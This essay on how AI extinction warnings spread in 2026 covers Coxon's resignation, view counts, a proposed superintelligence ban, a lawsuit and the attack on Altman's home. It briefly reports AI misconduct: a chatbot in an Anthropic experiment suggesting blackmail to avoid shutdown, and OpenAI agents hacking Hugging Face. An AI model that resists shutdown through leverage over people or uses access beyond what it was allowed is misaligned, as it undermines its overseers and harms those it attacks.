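Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers' fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". Within a day, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

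That figure frightened people who had never heard of P(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to anyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Listeners treated the figure as an alarm, perhaps because it came from someone whose job was to prevent the disaster. This may somewhat reassure speakers who worry that a figure as low as 10% will sound like Pascal's mugging. According to Axios, many others took the post for a public relations blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation.

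Coxon's evidence about Anthropic was limited. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. On the other hand, he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

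Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. Among other journalists, Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed nothing that was not already public. The complaint is fair about the evidence but less fair about the remedy, since Coxon's sixth post said that solving the problem might require a temporary ban on improving models. Forlini also saw an advantage in the vagueness, because other researchers might find it easier to speak up if nobody expected them to bring proof.

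Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, but he wrote that this did not mean halting training. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concluded that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in charge of it.

The warning also moved at least one person who did not believe it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that he doubted agents built on language models could become superintelligent or cause extinction, but he found it stunning that employees would say they were building something that might kill everyone and keep building it. He blamed the summer's hacking incidents on a narrow kind of system, agents that run for days without supervision,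 with hacking tools and few safeguards. He wanted companies to stop building them, called a boycott a good start and suggested that Congress might be next. His response would be a success for a speaker who wants political pressure on the companies, but a failure for one who wants the public to understand superintelligence.

### Checking the view counts

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's reach with that of two earlier resignations. Other sources give higher figures for two of the three.

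| Resignation | What the post said | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril", from several crises at once | About 1 million at first, later more than 7 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 100 million overnight, 150 million after two days, 169 million after five |

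The one million figure for Sharma appears to be an early count. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* traces it to a Forbes report from the afternoon of the day he posted. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* puts the total at more than seven million. Sharma therefore probably reached slightly more people than Leike. Coxon's lead over Sharma is still very large, but it is at most about 24 to 1, not 170 to 1.

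None of these numbers is a count of people. Huamani (2026) writes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and someone who scrolls past the same post three times can add three views. X also counts a view whether or not the person reads the post. The 790,000 likes that paddo reports, about one for every 214 views, are a better sign of interest.

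### Why this one spread

The three resignations carried fairly different messages. Leike accused a company of neglecting safety. Sharma described a world with many problems, including AI, and left to write and study poetry. Only Coxon said that AI could kill the reader, and when. Lichtenberg and paddo both treat the messages as the same, so they look elsewhere for the cause of the different reactions. Coxon's blunter wording is a serious candidate, but it can't be sufficient, because Yudkowsky's was blunter still and got a laugh.

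paddo argues that the replies made the difference. Earlier resignations met silence from inside the companies, whereas this time Hubinger and other current employees said that Coxon was right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding the same opinion speak up once a few others have done so. This is the change Soares hopes for when he asks people to stop softening what they say.

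Confirmation makes the warning more informative about what people at the companies believe, but it doesn't show that they are right about AI. The companies had also not been completely silent before Coxon. When Leike resigned, Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Altman was agreeing only that the company should work harder, not that everyone might die, as Hubinger did.

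Lichtenberg puts most weight on anger about data centres. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Several polling organisations found that majority opposition first appeared in February and March 2026. By September at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction. The mood had also darkened because OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an event closer to the warning itself. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that "fear sells" and compares the public to ground that stayed damp for years while people struck matches on it, then dried out in 2026.

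However, opposition to data centres was already high in July 2026, before Coxon's warning, when AI company employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter drew far less attention than Coxon did. The table sorts seven warnings by the three explanations given so far.

| Warning | Says AI may kill everyone | People building AI publicly back it | Most Americans already oppose data centres |
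|---|---|---|---|
| TIME article, March 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leike, May 2024 | No | In part | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Yes | Few | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | No | No | Opinion was turning |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two warnings that drew the widest response, the CAIS statement and Coxon's posts, both mentioned extinction and had the backing of people who build AI. Anger about data centres was absent in 2023, so a warning could draw a wide response without it. But that anger may explain why a little-known researcher could get such a response in 2026, when in 2023 it had taken the heads of three companies. Seven cases are too few to separate the causes, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known.

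Chance could also account for much of the difference. Posts spread by compounding, as each round of readers passes them on to the next. If one post gains 25% more new readers per round than another, by the fifteenth round it is reaching about 28 times as many people (1.25^15 ≈ 28), which is roughly Coxon's lead over Leike. A small cause might therefore be enough, such as an influential supporter who happens to be online in the first hour.

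An experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006 shows how much luck can affect what becomes popular. They let about 14,000 people download unknown songs and divided most of them among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the same song could be a hit in one world and a flop in another. Nobody can rerun Coxon's warning to see how it would have done a second time. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* notes that the warning was his first tweet, so he can't have had an established audience waiting for it, which is some evidence for luck.

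He did have help. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Lambert considers this ordinary, opportunistic media work and thinks nobody involved expected the result. That seems right. Planning can explain why the post started well, but almost none of the announcements campaigners plan reach 169 million views.

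### Availability cascades

Psychologists use the term availability heuristic for people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1999 article on risk regulation, Kuran and Sunstein described how this habit can feed on itself:

1. Someone makes a striking claim about a danger, and the media repeat it.
2. Because people keep hearing of the danger, it comes to mind more easily, and they judge it more likely.
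3. They talk about it, which makes it more available to others.
4. People who know little about it assume that so many others must have good reasons. People who have doubts keep quiet, to avoid seeming callous or foolish.
5. Politicians respond to the concern, and their response becomes another reason to take the danger seriously.

Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately start or steer such a process "availability entrepreneurs". The five steps can happen whether or not the claim is true. View counts look the same whether a preference cascade is revealing opinions people already had or an availability cascade is giving them new ones.

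A crowd's agreement can add little evidence that a warning is true. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning that they initially think is equally likely to be true or false. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and each hears what earlier people decided but not what their hints were. The first two follow their own hints. If both say "true", a third person whose hint points to "false" has two hints against one, so it is sensible to say "true" as well. Everyone afterwards does the same, whatever their hints. The chance that the first two hints are both right is 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3), and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9, so a cascade that starts with two matching hints is right 80% of the time. That figure stays the same even after a hundred million people have joined in, because all but the first two are copying.

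In this example, true claims start cascades more often than false ones because the first speakers know something. So it matters who spoke first and what they knew, not how many people followed. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had seen unreleased AI systems and could hear what their colleagues said in private. But Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company, and Marks still works with Hubinger, so their opinions are less independent than the hints in the example, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

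Lambert thinks the episode did harm. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes biological risks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously. He fears that this middle position has become hard to hold. People who want to speed up AI development can now dismiss all safety work as mass delusion. A reader replied that the attack on Hugging Face had already shown a substantial risk of losing control. Lambert and the reader disagreed about how dangerous AI is, and most people will judge the warning's effect by how dangerous they think it is.

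### Paid videos

ControlAI, a British campaign group that briefs legislators, pays popular YouTube creators to cover AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on the group's own channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

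The comparison shows that it is far easier to reach people through a channel that already has an audience than to build a new one. It doesn't show that the paid videos persuaded anyone, or that they were cheap, since the fee ControlAI paid is not public. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His followers might trust a warning more when it comes from a sceptic, or discount it when they learn that a campaign group paid for it.

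Another creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video drew few views at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Because the video stayed the same, the more vivid title probably caused much of the increase, although YouTube may have promoted the video for other reasons at the same time. But someone who clicks on "murder" and finds a laboratory test may trust the next warning less.

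Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, tells creators to drop the field's jargon. He practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more, whereas nobody understood "recursive self-improvement". These people had already agreed to chat, and wanting to hear more does not mean they believed him. Still, they did not dismiss him for saying it, although many of Soares's critics would expect them to.

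### From warnings to a bill

Politicians were already drafting laws when Coxon resigned. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill's first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. It combined concerns about extinction and data centres six months before Coxon's post did so by accident.

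On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill as uncertain but presented it as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. After the post, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Senator Ted Cruz, who had called the risk "scary as hell", spoke on the television programme *The View* about a bill on catastrophic risks. He was writing it with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had already been working on the bill for quite a while.

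Rozen reported for Reuters that the political reaction was broader than after earlier statements by AI company employees, and that it included lawmakers who rarely took a forceful part in the debate. Democrats led the response, but the Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. The warning of extinction had heightened concern, but when two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to OpenAI, they asked about something that had already happened, its runaway agents.

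Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The other is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also do the following, as the senator's office set out in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders):

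- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has written safety rules
- create a cabinet-level agency that could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of a superintelligence
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

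The bill is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in TIME, without the airstrikes. The sponsors justify it partly by citing promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and say the bill would hold the companies to them. Their language is a little milder than Yudkowsky's. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", which stops short of saying that everyone would die.

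Because the remedy is severe, its definitions matter. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has force because today's leading models match or exceed most people at many kinds of mental work, and a prosecutor could argue that this is a "broad range" of tasks. Soares blamed the failure of SB 1047 partly on a remedy too weak for the danger it was meant to address. The superintelligence bill runs the opposite risk, since a definition broad enough to cover dangerous systems could also ban the ones people use to write emails.

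Congress had not passed the bill by early December. The Democrats won back Congress in November, and Casar then named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next session. President Trump still favours rapid development, although he has said he is somewhat open to more safeguards.

### Executives' words in court

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded to Coxon's resignation in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* (Public Citizen). Two months later, on 12 November 2026, it joined three other non-profits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the complaint relies on recent cyberattacks by AI systems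 and on the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology might destroy humanity. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. Under this law a court can order a company to stop a practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property because of it, so fear of a future extinction is not enough. California's highest court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its resources to counter the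 practice, and these groups may be able to sue on that basis. No court has ruled on their claims.

The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs. A company can usually defend itself by saying that it did not know of a danger or that the danger is fanciful, but both defences are awkward when its chief executive has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. However, a warning that AI in general could kill everyone doesn't prove that any particular model is unsafe, and the companies can answer that they gave the warnings to get the risk under control.

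Even if the lawsuit fails, it could lead lawyers to advise executives to say less, which would widen the gap Coxon described between what they say in private and in the press. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that each will have to disclose its risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Shareholders could sue a company that leaves out a danger its senior employees have described on X.

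## Violence and despair blamed on the warnings

Five months before Coxon's post, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man charged with the attack had written about humanity's "impending extinction", and some people in the industry and the White House blamed the attack on those who warn of extinction. Others fear that the warnings make people despair.

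### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the firebomb set fire to an outside gate at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

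Police say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he used it to call for the killing of AI executives and investors and to admit that he had tried to kill Altman. Prosecutors do not describe an accomplice.

eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he had already called AI's course "a race to the grave" on the chat platform Discord. In December 2025 he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (Fortune, 2026). The quoted words don't mention violence, and someone planning a peaceful act, such as writing to a senator, could have posted them too.

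In May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had acted because of a mental health crisis, according to Newsday (2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. In response to the complaint that she overcharged him to please a powerful man, the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said she would have treated an attack on "any average San Franciscan" the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

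ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a July hearing where Ward said the accused man had been suffering from acute psychosis. His diagnosis made him eligible to seek treatment instead of prosecution, but Ward was not pursuing that for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The prosecution's allegations have not been proven in court.

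### The accusation and the replies

A week after the attack, Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, had called some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said that such ideas "do have consequences". Lehane criticised both people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beach house and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity.

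Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told the doomers to look at "what they have helped incite". NonZero Newsletter recounts that he singled out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Weiss-Blatt, who had earlier criticised campaigners for testing their messages, read some of the suspect's posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had shaped a long radicalisation.

Some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages, had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him about it. PauseAI has an obvious interest in distancing itself from him, but it gave details that can be checked,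 including the embarrassing fact that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack. The group does this when it bans someone, but colleagues stopped the deletion because investigators might need the messages.

Critics also pointed out that the industry had used the same language. Altman signed the CAIS statement and told senators that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Gizmodo complained that executives used frightening predictions to sell their products and then told everyone else to calm down. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't answer Lehane, because if talk of extinction makes violence more likely, it does so whoever is talking. A warning from the head of an AI company may even be more frightening than one from a blogger. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

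### The causal claim

Several claims are mixed together in this dispute, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Claim | Evidence from this case |
|---|---|
| The suspect believed AI would probably cause extinction | Strong, from his posts and an interview he gave before the attack |
| Public warnings helped to give him this belief | Plausible, though he may have joined the forums because he was already afraid |
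| The belief contributed to the attack | Strong if the document is his, though his lawyer blames psychosis |
| He would not have attacked anyone if public language had been milder | Almost none |

Lehane's word "consequences" is accurate if the belief only contributed to the attack. To "incite" normally means to urge people to do something, and Soares and Yudkowsky urge governments to sign a treaty. Neither word establishes what would have happened if the warnings had been milder. The suspect might have reached the same conclusion from the technology itself, or from films. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he might have attached his fear to something else, since delusions often draw on whatever is in the news. Or milder warnings might have prevented the attack, and one case isn't enough to tell.

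People also commit violence over AI for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. Days earlier, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and the councilman found a note on his doorstep reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) cites a Princeton group that counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. It is not clear that anyone would be safer if people warned about electricity bills instead of extinction.

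Belief in the danger is a very poor predictor of violence. The share of Americans who told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity represents about 140 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anybody. But the warnings could still contribute to violence, because an increase in a tiny risk can matter when so many people are exposed to it. Suppose that one in 100 million believers would attack someone in a given year, and that harsher language doubles that rate. That would add one or two attacks a year across the country, any of which might kill someone. No experiment on a few thousand people could detect such an effect.

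### Research on rhetoric and violence

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes the most developed case against apocalyptic language. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and feel less bound by ordinary moral rules. Her examples include the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought industrial technology was ruining humanity.

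The mechanism is plausible, but Abrams chose violent movements to illustrate it. Jehovah's Witnesses also expect the present world to end soon, but they refuse to fight in wars. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. If so many peaceful people hold apocalyptic beliefs, something other than those beliefs must explain why a few believers kill.

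Another of her examples is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came from an online community where fear of AI is common. The dead include a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent. Whatever the group believed about AI, killing them would not have slowed its development, so the case is weak evidence that fear of extinction leads to violence against the industry.

A 2022 review by Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd of how media affect radicalisation is probably the best summary of the experiments. In the experiments they combined, material that might radicalise people had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero and was much smaller than the average effect of fear appeals. The material had a slightly larger effect on people with aggressive personalities. Similarly, Nathan Kalmoe found in 2014 that mildly violent metaphors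 such as "fight" in political messages increased support for political violence among aggressive people.

Surveys in the same review found a stronger link, with exposure to radical content online correlating with radical attitudes or behaviour at between 0.2 and 0.3. That would explain less than a tenth of the differences between people, and some of the correlation must exist because radicals look for radical content. Most of the material was also more hostile than the usual extinction warning. The CAIS statement, for example, names no enemy and recommends nothing that an individual could do by force.

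This suggests that blame may matter more than severity. Susan Benesch, who studies the speech that precedes mass violence, says one of its hallmarks is the claim that another group poses a mortal threat to the audience. "AI may kill us all" attributes the threat to a technology, whereas "These executives are murdering your children" attributes it to specific people who can be found. Geoffrey Miller's advice to call AI developers evil is therefore riskier than Soares's advice to state the danger plainly, even though both would mention extinction. The distinction is imperfect because listeners know that people build AI, and Coxon's complaint that two companies were "gambling with our lives" falls in between.

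Abrams wants companies to be open about the risks, avoid "doomerism" and base their narrative on "facts and not fear". This is good advice about tone, but it doesn't settle what a researcher should say if they believe there is a 10% chance of extinction. Reporting that number honestly will frighten people. The researcher could still give the odds without insults, and add that attacking people would be wrong and would not help.

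Survey figures on tolerance of violence also need careful reading. Robert Pape, a political scientist who tracks a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence in support of their beliefs, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that violence over AI would not surprise him. Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that inattentive respondents and vague questions inflate survey estimates of this tolerance. Earlier estimates of support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5%. After correcting for both problems, Westwood and colleagues put it at 2.9%. That is still nearly eight million American adults, but almost none of them will do anything violent.

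### What the groups do about it

The main groups condemned the attack at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing damages the cause more.

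Research on other movements mostly supports the view that violence damages a cause. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to topple a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. The comparison can't prove that violence caused the difference, and it may not apply to a campaign to regulate an industry. But violence looks even less promising as a way to get AI regulated. Several companies and at least two countries are racing to build advanced AI, so killing one executive would not stop them, and it would make legislators less willing to be seen with anyone who shared the killer's fears.

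Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, denied that the AI safety community was to blame for violence. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and said that preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". People who study s-risks had already drawn up guidelines in 2019, partly to prevent violence.

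Friends and moderators may be well placed to help. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that in 64% of cases the offender had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism. About a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder. A moderator who sees an ambiguous message could therefore do more than issue a warning, for instance by talking to the person privately or asking someone close to them to check on them. Most such messages will be harmless, and if moderators reported them all to the police, people would soon stop talking to them.

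PauseAI argues that peaceful movements prevent violence, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". The suspect had found a peaceful movement and, if the charges are true, it didn't stop him. But he had hardly taken part in it, so his case is a poor test of the argument. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, told Fortune that when the attack took place she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Campaigns like hers may help by giving frightened people something lawful to do, but they also spread the fear, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

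### Anxiety and changed plans

Warnings are likely to distress far more people than they make violent. Abrams describes the trailer for a 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc*, in which someone says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he had stopped saving for retirement. The same year, a student told *Forbes* that she had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She then went to work for the Center for AI Safety, so her fear did not make her passive.

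These stories are about unusual people, and the data on everyone else are poor. In a 2024 study of 300 people in Saudi Arabia, Alkhalifah and colleagues reported that 96% felt a fear of death connected with advances in AI. That is very unlikely to be true of the general public anywhere, and the figure probably reflects who answered and how the questions introduced the subject. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, most Americans said that AI worried them little in daily life. Later polls have found more concern, but people can tell a pollster that they are "very concerned" without being distressed day to day.

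Researchers have asked better questions about climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. About 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and about four in ten hesitated to have children. Researchers doing a similar survey about AI would have to ask about sleep, work, study and children as well as concern. They would also have to separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment, since a student who gives up a degree because AI may take the job it leads to is not reacting to an extinction warning.

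Low odds may do little to comfort people who are already frightened. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. For a possible loss of $20, the answers were $1 and $18. The odds affected people's answers much less for pain than for money. Someone who hears that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying may therefore feel almost as bad as someone who hears 90%.

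The two figures imply very different ways to live. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before a young person retires, a pension is worth about a tenth less to them, and they should still save for one. At 90%, it loses nine tenths of its value, and Soares's decision makes sense. A speaker who gives the 10% figure could add that it leaves a 90% chance of needing a pension.

### Distress and inaction

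Distress is bad in itself, but distressed people don't necessarily give up. In 2022 Ogunbode and colleagues published a study of more than 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. Those with more negative feelings about climate change had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They also did more for the environment in 24 of them, and were more likely to join climate protests in 12. Anxiety may lead people to act, or campaigning may make people anxious by exposing them to more bad news. Either way, the idea that fear stops people from acting doesn't fit the results in most of these countries.

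Fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will make a difference, is the more likely cause of inaction, as Witte's model of fear and efficacy predicts. It doesn't seem common about extinction in general, since nearly everyone Coleman and colleagues asked thought the risk could be reduced. "Everyone will die" invites fatalism more than "everyone will die if we build this" does, because the second includes a way to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares put that condition in their title, but people who repeat the warning often leave it out.

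## Warnings of suffering and digital hell

A warning of digital hell depends on more assumptions than a warning of extinction, including assumptions about consciousness, motives and power. The people who study these scenarios have mostly been warier of publicity than those who warn of extinction. One of their fears was that readers who took the warning seriously would start to see extinction as an escape from suffering.

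### Four premises

A digital hell requires four things to be true:

1. Software can suffer. A simulated person or an uploaded brain would feel pain and not merely behave as if it did.
2. Copying is cheap. Once one such mind exists, its owner can run a million copies for the price of the computing power.
3. Some agent has a reason to make these minds suffer, or to leave them suffering.
4. Nothing stops it.

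The third premise covers several motives. An AI might torture simulated people, or threaten to, so that an opponent who cares about them makes concessions. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity that worked on s-risks, thought in 2019 that such threats "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* adds sadism aided by advanced technology and the exploitation of artificial minds on an enormous scale. An AI could exploit such minds without malice, for example by simulating people to predict their behaviour while caring as little about their pain as factory farmers care about a hen's.

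If each of the four premises has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Someone who finds every step as likely as not should therefore think the whole scenario quite unlikely. But a 6% chance of an outcome like this would still be terrifying, so the calculation does not refute the warning.

The answer also depends heavily on the third premise. If threats, cruelty and indifference each had an independent 20% chance of supplying a motive, the chance of at least one would be 49% (1 − 0.8³), close to the 50% in the example. If each had a 2% chance, the probability of the third premise would fall to about 6%, and that of the whole scenario to less than 1%. Nobody has data that could show which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

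Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each detail can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although a break in relations with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to believe. A description of a digital hell that explains who built it, why, and what the prisoners experience could have the same effect.

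Describing a simulated torture chamber could also make people take the danger of AI less seriously. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged an event less likely when its description listed unusual examples, and most people would probably consider a simulated torture chamber an unusual example of AI going wrong.

### Who accepts the first premise

Many people believe that software could feel something, at least in the future. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. It defines subjective experience as having a point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The table gives the median answers.

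| Chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Opinions varied greatly among both researchers and the public. In the survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI would *never* have subjective experience at 10%, and the median member of the public put it at 25%. The answers are more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

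An AI might have experiences, such as seeing colours, without being able to suffer. The survey also did not ask about uploaded human brains, which some people might find easier to imagine in pain than a chatbot. Still, both medians for 2100 are above the 50% in the example. People who disbelieve a warning of digital hell may therefore accept that software could be conscious but doubt that anyone would have a motive to make it suffer.

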